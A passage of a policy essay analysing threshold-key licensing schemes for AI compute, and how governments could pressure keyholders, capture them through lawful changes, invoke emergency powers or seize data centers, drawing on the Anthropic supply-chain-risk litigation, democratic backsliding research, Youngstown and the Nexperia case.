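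Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26 while the case continued, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (*anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*). The department could still stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, though not on its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government still said it couldn't trust Anthropic, citing the company's hostility in the press. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She also found that they had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that the statute did not let them bar defense contractors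 from doing unrelated business with the company.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the majority opinion, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not to punish it for its views on regulation. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.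 They also thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

The judges disagreed most about what counts as a supply chain risk. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that these words describe enemies with bad intentions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read them more literally, taking "deny" to mean just "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, the department can consider a company's actions and ignore its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers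 unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, shares her concern. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggested a different purpose.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

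If the majority's reading survives, American keyholders would be more exposed to it than Anthropic was. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic turned out not to have that ability, but keyholders would have it, because they could decline to sign the next license. The phrase "to decline to grant or allow" fairly describes what they do. The government could argue that a cluster with private keyholders is a supply chain risk because of how it works, whoever the keyholders are. But the penalty is exclusion from federal supply chains, which would hardly affect a keyholder that sells nothing to the government or its contractors.

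### What refusal cost and what it preserved

Anthropic lost much of its government business within days. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude, and the Department of War canceled its contracts. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, they could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The March injunction limited the damage, but the D.C. Circuit's decision keeps the company out of the department's supply chains.

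Anthropic kept both restrictions, and the government punished it without forcing it to supply an unrestricted model. The company also remained useful to the government. In April it was discussing its new Mythos model with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA had started using the model. An auditor or a university that held a key would have less to bargain with, because the government might want only its signature.

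Anthropic's refusal did not, however, stop the military from using AI in the ways Anthropic objected to. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Anthropic also couldn't see how the military used the copies of Claude the military already had. Keyholders can achieve more by refusing, because enough of them together can stop the chips. A government therefore has less reason to stop dealing with them, as it could with Anthropic, and more reason to keep pressuring them.

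Timing would also be harder for keyholders than for Anthropic, which had ample money and good lawyers and waited 27 days between the president's order and Lin's injunction. A cluster on weekly licenses would have needed three or four new approvals in that time, and its keyholders would have had to refuse each one without court protection.

### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose all nine keyholders in a 7-of-9 scheme are within a state's reach, and each has a 50% chance of yielding to pressure. If they decide independently, there are 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, equally likely combinations of yielding and refusing. Seven keyholders yield in 36 of these combinations, eight yield in 9 of them, and all nine yield in 1. The state therefore gets the seven approvals it needs in 46 of 512 cases, or about 9% of the time.

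Suppose instead that a single threat makes either all nine keyholders yield or none of them. Each keyholder is as likely to yield as before, but the state now succeeds 50% of the time.

Adding keyholders helps only if they decide independently. In that case, going from nine keyholders with a threshold of seven to 18 with a threshold of 14 cuts the state's chance of success from 9% to about 1.5%. If all 18 give in or refuse together, the chance stays at 50%, as it would with 100 keyholders. Real groups probably fall somewhere between. If there is a one-in-four chance that all nine give in or refuse together, and they otherwise decide independently, the state succeeds about 19% of the time.

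The benefit of independence also depends on how likely each keyholder is to resist:

| Chance that each keyholder yields | State gets 7 of 9, independent decisions | State gets 7 of 9, one threat moves everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 50% | 9% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

Independence between keyholders protects a scheme only when the threshold is higher than the number of keyholders likely to give in. In a 5-of-9 scheme whose keyholders each yield half the time, independence makes no difference, since the state's chance of success is 50% either way. When nearly everyone yields, independence slightly helps the state, because it can reach the threshold without the few who hold out.

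Designers therefore need to look for anything that could be used to pressure several keyholders at once. An auditor that depends on federal contracts and a university that depends on federal grants do different work, but a president could threaten both with the same budget decision. Two keyholders might share a bank, a cloud provider or a large donor. A government can also threaten other keyholders by punishing one in public. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment after what happened to Anthropic. In Russia, two rival companies gave in on the same day.

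Public punishment can also strengthen resistance. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did 149 former judges. Keyholders who had promised one another money and legal help might hold out longer than they would alone. Their decisions would no longer be independent, but in this case their commitments to each other would help them refuse.

### Hidden identities, duress signals and new keys

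A scheme might keep its keyholders' names secret so that officials can't find and threaten them. In the 1990s, Colombia hid the identities of judges in drug and terrorism cases to protect them from being murdered. But the Colombian state knew who its judges were, whereas AI keyholders might have to hide from the state itself. Officials could pressure whoever chooses and vets the keyholders to name them, and intelligence agencies could trace the messages that carry requests and signatures.

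Even when secrecy works, outsiders cannot tell whether anonymous keyholders are independent, and a government could quietly fill the positions with its own people. An anonymous keyholder would also struggle to attract the kind of public support that Anthropic received. A sensible compromise might be to name the organizations but not the employees who operate their signing devices. This would make it harder to threaten an employee's family, though managers would still know the names and would themselves be exposed to threats.

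A duress signal lets someone under threat ask for help without the person making the threat noticing. The keyholder could have a second PIN that appears to work normally. Designers then have to choose what the device does after someone enters it:

- It could produce a worthless signature. The chips would reject the license, and officials at the site would soon know that someone had tricked them, possibly while the keyholder was still in the room with them.
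- It could produce a genuine signature and secretly alert the other keyholders. This is safer for the person under threat, but the state gets the approval it wanted.

The genuine signature seems the better choice if licenses expire quickly, because the other keyholders can refuse to renew them. The waiting period that would help keyholders challenge a legal order would also let the others cancel the approval before the chips accepted it. Officials who had read the design could still demand both PINs, or disconnect the device so that it couldn't send an alert. Requiring each device to report in every day would expose a disconnection, but it would also cause a false alarm whenever a keyholder's network failed. A keyholder whose child is in custody may also decide not to risk sending any signal.

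Keyholders can protect themselves against stolen keys by replacing them regularly. With a threshold signature, they can replace their shares of the signing key without changing the public key, so the method works for chips with a hardwired public key. Cryptographers call this proactive secret sharing. A state that obtained four shares in January and three replacement shares in June could not combine them to meet a threshold of seven. The method depends on keyholders deleting their old shares, because any seven from January would still be enough to sign, and officials could look for former keyholders who had kept theirs. It does not protect a keyholder whom officials force to sign with a current share.

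A scheme could also rotate its keyholders through short terms, which give officials less time to identify a keyholder and find something to threaten. But short terms also mean more frequent appointments, and each one gives the government a chance to influence who is chosen.

Short licenses are useful mainly because they force a state to repeat its pressure, so unused approvals should expire quickly too. Suppose a license needs signatures from seven of nine keyholders, the state demands approval every week, and each keyholder who has not yet signed has a 50% chance of yielding that week. If signatures from earlier weeks remain valid, the state has a 60% chance of collecting seven within two weeks and a 91% chance within three. If every request starts from zero, its chance of getting even one license is 17% after two weeks and 25% after three. The lower figures may still understate the risk,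 because someone who has given in once is likely to do so again.

A state cannot keep the chips running by silencing keyholders, but it can shut down a cluster it can't control that way. Under a 7-of-9 rule, arresting three keyholders would be enough. Designers could name substitutes for keyholders who disappear, but a state could then keep making arrests until it reached substitutes willing to sign.

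## Emergency powers and power grabs that arrive as lawful orders

A government that can change the law may not need to threaten keyholders. It can pass a statute that replaces them, or declare an emergency and order them to sign under powers the legislature granted decades earlier. Keyholders who have promised to follow the law then have no obvious grounds to refuse, even if the leader giving the order wants to use the compute to stay in power permanently.

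### Taking power by lawful steps

Autocratic legalism means taking or entrenching power through steps that are each formally lawful. The political scientist Javier Corrales first used the phrase to describe Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela. Chávez had parliament grant him new powers, reinterpreted old laws to suit his goals, and declined to enforce laws that stood in his way. In *Autocratic Legalism*, Scheppele (2018) puts more weight on new laws. The leaders she studies win an election, claim that the result entitles them to remove limits on their power, and rewrite the rules until voters can no longer vote them out.

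*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015) examines individual practices instead of whole governments. A politician who sues critics for libel or prosecutes an opponent for an ordinary crime is using laws that healthy democracies also have. Varol finds such practices in the United States too, so keyholders cannot rule them out just because their country holds fair elections.

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls a similar process executive aggrandizement. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, and for each change they can point to a vote or to a decree by a freely elected official. Keyholders would probably find Bermeo's definition the easiest to apply because it requires only a chronological list of changes, whereas Scheppele's depends partly on a leader's intent.

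Keyholders are more likely to face a gradual takeover than a sudden one. Huq and Ginsburg (2018), in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, distinguish abrupt collapses of democracy from gradual erosion and find that erosion has become more common in recent decades.

### How a government could capture a keyholder body

Suppose nine keyholders control a cluster under a 7-of-9 rule, and the government appoints two of them. The government could take control in three steps, each with a respectable explanation.

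| Change in the law | Official reason | Rule afterward | Government's keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 7-of-9 | 2 |
| A new security clearance disqualifies two keyholders, and a minister names their successors | Protection against spies | 7-of-9 | 4 |
| The legislature adds two seats, which the minister fills | Heavier workload | 7-of-11 | 6 |
| A simple majority becomes enough | Faster approvals | 6-of-11 | 6 |

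Governments in Hungary, Poland and Venezuela have made changes like these to courts and election authorities, which are also small groups of people who can obstruct a leader.

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Because the most senior judges ran the courts, this opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies, according to Scheppele. Poland's government proposed in 2017 to let the justice minister fire lower-court presidents during the six months after a new law passed. In Venezuela, the legislature needed a two-thirds vote to choose members of the National Electoral Council. When it fell short in December 2014, a supreme court friendly to the government made the appointments. A keyholder scheme also needs a rule for filling seats when the appointers disagree, and whoever benefits from that rule has a reason to cause the disagreement.

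Orbán's party also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15. At the same time, it gave the court a new duty to hear complaints from individuals, so the court plausibly needed more judges. Scheppele notes that critics could not tell whether the government was packing the court or supporting it. Venezuela went further in 2004, expanding its supreme court from 20 justices to 32.

Keyholder schemes can make packing harder by defining the threshold as a share of the seats. Suppose a government holds four of nine keys. If the threshold stays fixed at seven, the government needs only three new seats. If the threshold must always be at least seven-ninths of the total, the government needs 14 new seats, for 18 of 23 keys, and a legislature would struggle to justify adding that many because of workload.

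A government can also change the threshold. From 1995, Hungary's constitution required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for writing a new constitution. But two-thirds of parliament could amend the constitution, including the four-fifths rule. Orbán's party won 68% of the seats in 2010 with 53% of the vote, and repealed the rule that year. A 7-of-9 rule would be just as weak if five keyholders could vote to replace it with 5-of-9. Poland's parliament instead raised a threshold in December 2015, requiring at least 13 judges to hear the Constitutional Tribunal's most important cases and two-thirds of them to agree on a ruling. This made it harder for the tribunal to strike down laws. Similarly, raising k would make it easier for a government to shut down a cluster.

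An emergency exception can replace several of these steps. In 1999 a constituent assembly that Chávez had summoned declared a legislative emergency, which allowed it to rewrite the constitution (Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, 2019). His supporters held 95% of the assembly's seats after winning about 60% of the vote. During an emergency, a keyholder statute could similarly require only three signatures, or let a minister sign for anyone who fails to respond.

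Finally, a government can prosecute people who won't cooperate. In December 2009 a Venezuelan judge, María Lourdes Afiuni, released a banker who had been held awaiting trial for longer than the law allowed. Police arrested her that day, and President Chávez said on television that she should get 30 years in prison. Prosecutors charged her with corruption. A keyholder would be withholding an approval rather than issuing a ruling, but prosecutors could also charge that as an ordinary offense, such as obstruction or abuse of office.

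Keyholders are harder to replace than judges. A judge's authority comes from the law, so a statute can end it overnight. A dismissed keyholder still has a working key, and the successor has none until they are enrolled in the scheme. With a threshold signature, issuing new shares under the same public key normally takes the cooperation of at least k current keyholders. If the chips check separate signatures, someone has to install firmware that recognizes the successor's key. In the example above, the government's two appointees would need help from five other keyholders to enroll the first replacement.

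Those five might well agree, since the replacement is lawful and looks routine. Keyholders who want to prevent a capture would therefore have to resist during a dispute about security clearances, perhaps years before anyone asks them to approve a dangerous training run. Their resistance would achieve little if one company could sign the new firmware alone, because the government would need to persuade only that company.

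### What an emergency declaration unlocks

A president can declare an emergency in a day, while capturing a keyholder body takes time and a cooperative legislature. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration activates powers that Congress has written into other statutes. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, has cataloged 137 of these powers, and another 13 that become available if Congress declares the emergency.

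Some of these powers are broad. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) lists powers to take over or shut down communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval, and control domestic transportation. Goitein also reports that President Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. In 2019, he said "I didn't need to do this" when he declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund.

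The communications power comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606). In any national emergency, the president can close radio stations or have a government agency use them, with compensation for the owners. The president can do the same to wire communication facilities only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Requests and signatures would probably travel mostly over wires, so a president who made that proclamation could cut the keyholders off from the cluster.

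An agency that controlled the network under section 706 could delay or block the signatures that renew the chips' licenses. Blocking them would stop the chips when their licenses expired. The agency could not forge a signature, so section 706 would help a president shut down a cluster much more than run it. The government could argue that a data center is itself a facility for wire communication, but that is a stretch. Even if a court agreed, the government would gain control of the equipment without the signatures it needs to keep it running.

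The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) applies to threats that come largely from abroad. It lets a president block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. It could support an order forbidding a cluster's operator to deal with foreign keyholders, which would also reduce the number of available signatures. The Act also includes a power to "direct and compel", and government lawyers might argue that a president could use it to make an American keyholder sign for a cluster with foreign investors. No court has considered that argument, and the Supreme Court's recent reading of the Act makes it less likely to succeed.

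Keyholders in other countries should expect similar laws. Some 90% of constitutions contain rules for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*.

### The ruling against the emergency tariffs

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country, saying that drug trafficking and the trade deficit were emergencies. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that regulating does not usually include taxing, and that the eight other verbs in the same clause give no power to raise revenue (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2026).

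Roberts and two other justices also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires officials who claim an extraordinary power to show clear authorization from Congress. They found it telling that nobody had used the Act for tariffs between 1977 and 2025. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Either approach would help a keyholder ordered to sign under an old emergency statute, because Congress wrote none of those statutes with AI compute in mind. The Court had taken a similar view of President Biden's student debt forgiveness plan, which relied on an emergency power to "waive or modify" loan terms.

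The dissenters would not apply the major questions doctrine to a statute about foreign affairs. A government that wanted a training run would almost certainly call it a matter of national security, and judges might accept that argument more readily in a case about weapons than in one about import taxes.

The tariff case also shows how much a president can do while a lawsuit continues. Trump announced the worldwide tariffs on April 2, 2025. Lower courts ruled against them but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled more than ten months later. In that time, a cluster that needed a new license each week would have received about 46 licenses. Importers could at least seek refunds, but the computing done under those licenses could not be undone.

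After losing in court, Trump imposed new tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days. That section concerns balance-of-payments deficits, and government lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that it had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. A keyholder who defeats one order in court should expect another that cites a different law. Political Wire's *Trump Finds Ways Around Adverse Court Rulings* (2026) says the *Washington Post* reached a similar conclusion about the administration's many court defeats.

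An essay on the legal blog Notice & Comment proposes that when Congress has passed a specific statute that would ordinarily govern an action, courts should presume that a broad emergency statute adds no new power to take that action. Under that rule, a president could not use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to escape the Defense Production Act's limits on production-priority orders.

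Judges have been much less willing to ask whether an emergency exists. Goitein describes several cases where courts interpreted the statute themselves but accepted the president's account of the facts, and others where they held or suggested that they could not review a declaration at all. Farber thinks frequent emergency claims have begun to make courts more skeptical (*The National Security Scam*, 2026). For now, a keyholder would do better to argue that a statute doesn't cover compelled signatures than that the president invented the threat.

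### Emergencies and democratic decline

The best statistical evidence on emergencies is *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%.

The political scientists Lührmann and Rooney measured democratic erosion using ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which asks more than 3,000 experts to assess countries' institutions. They found 54 substantial declines in the ratings, combined these with two sources on declared emergencies, and controlled for other influences on democracy, including economic development and inequality. Democracy collapsed in 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency, according to the 2019 figures in their Good Authority article.

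The 75% is a relative increase, so a democracy with a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year would have a 3.5% chance during an emergency. The estimate doesn't prove that emergencies cause the decline, because a coup attempt or an economic collapse could lead to both. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Turkey's 2016 emergency fits both descriptions. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared it after soldiers had tried to overthrow him, then used it to jail more than 40,000 people and fire more than 140,000.

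Other scholars give emergency powers a smaller role. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics. Scheppele argues that autocratic legalists avoid declaring emergencies as a first resort because citizens have learned to see them as a warning sign. A comparison by the Israel Democracy Institute suggests that leaders can combine emergency powers with other legal changes. In India in 2018 and 2019, emergency measures followed by a constitutional change effectively ended Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy.

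Emergency laws commonly relax the usual checks, and this evidence is a reason against doing so. If a keyholder scheme automatically required fewer signatures during an emergency, it would offer the least protection when the risk of a power grab was probably higher than usual. But refusing every request during an emergency would be an overreaction, since most emergencies do not lead to democratic decline. A keyholder who watched only for emergencies would miss the slower methods that Scheppele describes.

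### The keyholder's dilemma

A recently reelected government could pass a law requiring keyholders to approve any training run that the president certifies as vital to national security. The president could then certify a system that will monitor the government's opponents. If the legislature voted properly and the courts upheld the law, keyholders who obey every lawful order would approve the run, and so offer no protection against autocratic legalism. A keyholder could refuse because they consider the order illegitimate, but they would then be exercising a power that nobody elected them to hold.

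The best case for obedience starts with the fact that voters can replace a president at the next election, but not an auditor or a university that holds a key. Many leaders whom scholars call autocratic legalists also had popular support. In 2008, 64% of Ecuador's voters approved the constitution that strengthened President Rafael Correa. Keyholders might also misjudge a threat because they cannot see the intelligence behind a request. Under a 7-of-9 rule, three keyholders could block an elected government's policy indefinitely, whether out of principle or because a donor or foreign state had asked them to. A government that expected this would have good reason never to join the scheme.

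People who override the usual rules to save democracy also have a poor record. Bermeo examined 12 successful coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012 whose leaders promised to hold elections and restore democracy. Few held competitive elections quickly. The coup leaders or their favored candidates won half of the elections that Western observers considered acceptable, and political and civil rights improved substantially only in Lesotho. Keyholders who refuse to sign are only loosely comparable to coup leaders, since they take no office and cannot use the cluster alone. Still, the record suggests that people who feel sure they are defending democracy deserve some suspicion.

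The case for letting keyholders use personal judgment draws on Scheppele's distinction between legalism and constitutionalism. Legalism requires only that a law be passed in the proper way, while constitutionalism also requires that it respect people's rights and leave future voters able to change their government. Democracies already let unelected judges block what the current majority wants to protect future majorities. Autocratic legalists often take over the constitutional court early, and keyholders may then be among the few people left who can refuse their orders.

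A wrong refusal also tends to be easier to correct than a wrong approval. If keyholders wrongly refuse, the government can apply again, publish more evidence, or persuade the doubters, and it has usually lost only time. But voters may have no later chance to reverse the decision if keyholders wrongly approve a system that helps a leader control elections or the police. This argument is weaker in a war, when people could die because of a few weeks' delay.

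Keyholders who exercise no judgment are useful against rogue employees and thieves, but not against a government that controls its legislature. A scheme meant to resist such a government has to give keyholders some discretion, and it is difficult to keep that discretion narrow. Keyholders could agree in advance to approve even policies they dislike, and to refuse only requests that would make the people making them harder to remove from power.

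The keyholders could also promise at the start to stop signing if any government controlled more than four keys, whatever law had given it the fifth. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) points out that small steps divide and disorient a leader's opponents. In the earlier example, nobody would resign over two extra seats, but a comparison with the original scheme shows that the government went from two of the nine keys to six of 11. Outsiders could check whether the keyholders kept their promise, and the keyholders would not need to guess at a leader's motives. The promise would not help against the law in the imagined case, which compels signatures without changing who holds the keys.

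### Rules that might narrow the choice

Designers could try to spare keyholders this decision by making certain orders unlawful, for example by writing the threshold into a constitution. That would protect it from ordinary legislation, but Orbán could amend Hungary's constitution with his party's votes alone, and Chávez replaced Venezuela's. More than half of populist leaders amend or rewrite their countries' constitutions, according to the Tony Blair Institute. The US Constitution is much harder to amend because three-quarters of the states must agree, but that also makes it unlikely that anyone could add a rule about chips.

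A treaty would stop one legislature from changing the rule for everyone, though governments usually keep a right to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice to withdraw. Designers should make the threshold at least as hard to change as to meet, wherever they write it. A scheme might need seven of nine keyholders to approve a license and eight to alter the rules. But then any two keyholders could block a necessary change, such as replacing a colleague who had lost a key.

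Another safeguard is to require approval from more than one branch of government before an emergency exception takes effect. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end Trump's border emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Because Congress had to act to stop him, he needed only just over a third of the votes in one house to block an override. If the emergency had required Congress's consent to begin, he would have needed a majority in both. Expiring licenses have the same advantage over an off switch, because the chips stop working unless the keyholders agree to renew them.

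Separate branches offer little protection if one party controls them all. Any member of Congress can force a vote on ending an emergency, but in 2025 House leaders changed the procedure to block such votes, as Goitein explains. A scheme could also require consent from some opposition legislators, although they could withhold it from a later government facing a real crisis. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) sees an opportunity for Congress to begin limiting these powers now.

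Presidents have found it easy to renew emergencies that are set to expire automatically. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. A House subcommittee called its 2023 hearing on the subject *Never-Ending Emergencies*. When Trump's 30-day control of the Washington police was about to expire in 2025, he said he would declare a national emergency to extend it. Goitein notes that none of the 137 emergency powers would have let him keep control.

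Chips could enforce an expiry date more strictly. Designers might let a chip accept licenses with five signatures instead of seven in an emergency, but have it permanently count the computation run under those licenses and stop accepting them after a fixed amount. Declaring a new emergency would not reset the count. The allowance would have to be small, because a month on a large cluster might be enough to produce a model that a leader could keep using after the exception ended.

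Designers could also require the government to publish its reasons for each order. Courts and other keyholders could then check those reasons, and officials would find it harder to change them later, as the government's lawyers found when critics quoted their earlier statement about section 122. But autocratic legalists are usually good at giving reasons. Hungary's government could say it needed extra judges to handle the workload, and few citizens follow the rules for appointing judges. Some requests for compute would also depend on secrets that the government could not safely publish.

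Publicity has sometimes delayed power grabs. In July 2017, crowds across Poland protested against three bills to bring the courts under political control, and the president, an ally of the government, vetoed two of them. Parliament passed revised versions that December, and he signed them.

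## Taking over the company or the data center

A government that can't get enough signatures can take the machines instead. It can send police to the data center or take control of the company that owns it. Both are forms of expropriation, in which a state takes property, or control of it, with or without compensation. The government then has the hardware, but a cluster also depends on outside supplies and services.

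### What comes with the site

| Item | Does the state get it with the site? | Who could still withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Building, cooling and grid connection | Yes | The power company, which the state can usually direct |
| Chips and networking equipment | Yes | Nobody |
| Unused license allowance | Yes, until it runs out | Nobody |
| Stored models | Yes, if the files are unencrypted | Whoever holds the decryption keys |
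| Signatures for new licenses | No | The keyholders |
| Skilled staff | Only if they stay | The staff |
| Signed firmware updates | No | The chip designer |
| Spare parts and new chips | Only what is in the storeroom | Manufacturers, often abroad |

A data center may be worth seizing for its grid connection alone. Developers often wait years for a connection, and a state that already had ungoverned chips could install them in the seized building.

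Stored models might be worth even more. Training software regularly saves the unfinished model so that a run can resume after a fault. A state could copy the latest save to ungoverned chips elsewhere and continue training. Encryption would prevent this only if nobody at the site could decrypt the files.

Staff and spare parts matter because large clusters break often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. Faulty chips and chip memory caused more than half of them. If the engineers left after a seizure, the state could waste much of its remaining license allowance on failed runs.

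Taking over a company can also give the state a key. Suppose five of nine keyholders must approve an action, and a government can already reach four of them. If the fifth is the cluster's operator, a government that takes over the operator can order it to sign and get the last approval it needs. Designers should therefore either assume from the start that the host state can reach an operator's key, or give operators no key. A state that took over the chip designer might gain the key that signs firmware, which could be more useful than any single keyholder's key.

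### Legal routes to control

A government has several lawful ways to take control, and most of them leave the owner with something.

- **Nationalization** makes the state the owner of the company, usually under a statute. The state also takes over the company's contracts and any key it holds.
- **Compulsory purchase** takes particular property at a price that a court can review. The US government can gain title to land on the day it files a declaration and deposits its estimate of the price with the court, which leaves the owner to argue about money. Servers are movable equipment, so the government would probably need separate authority to take them.
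- **Trusteeship** leaves the owner with legal title but gives an official the power to manage the company.
- **An order over corporate decisions** leaves the managers in place but lets a minister block or reverse what they decide.
- **A negotiated stake** gives the government shares or special rights with the company's agreement. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants. A "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad.

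A power to block decisions would help a state keep a company from moving its chips abroad, but it would not let the state start a training run. To do that, the state would need both the keyholders' signatures and managers who follow its instructions.

The US government might also take over AI development without taking over any company. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act's allocation power to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

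### Youngstown and the limits on an American seizure

The main US precedent on seizing companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay and run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and decided against granting that power in 1947, when it wrote a law on labor disputes.

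Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which tests a president's action by what Congress has said about it:

- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on the circumstances.
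- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its lowest and must come from the Constitution alone.

Jackson put Truman in the last category. A president who seized a data center without a statute would probably argue for the middle one, since Congress has never voted on seizing AI compute. The owner could reply that Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

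Congress did keep a narrower power, now at 50 U.S.C. § 3816. It lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses or fails to fill a mandatory order for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. An operator who couldn't deliver computing time because the keyholders had refused to sign might count as having failed to fill the order. But the statute covers "articles or materials", and a court might decide that computing time is neither.

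*Youngstown* offers little protection once Congress clearly authorizes a seizure. The Fifth Amendment would still require a public use and just compensation, but courts interpret public use broadly, so the owner and the government would mostly argue about the price. Keyholders who owned no property at the site might receive no compensation, and paying the owner would not restore the keyholders' veto.

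The government held the mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled, which was quick for a case of that importance. A government could use up a seized cluster's remaining licenses in that time.

### Nexperia's two halves

The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia shows that a state may gain little from controlling a company that operates in several countries. Nexperia's chips are cheap, standard parts for cars and electronics, and are far simpler than AI processors. Factories in Hamburg and Manchester make its wafers, the thin silicon discs that hold the chips. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, that packages and tests the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020.

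The United States added Wingtech to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in December 2024. Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) reports that by June 2025 the Dutch government knew Washington planned to extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on the list. It also reports that American officials indicated Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption. Zhang was planning to ship machines out of Nexperia's sites in Germany and Britain and to transfer patents to China, according to people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025).

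On September 30, the day Washington published its rule, Dutch economics minister Vincent Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. His order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. He could also block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Normal production could continue, and the state took no shares.

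Wingtech lost control of Nexperia mainly through a separate court case, which Nexperia's European executives started the next day. On October 7 the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes over how companies are run, suspended Zhang Xuezheng and appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote. It also placed all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. The minister's order played no role in the decision, according to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

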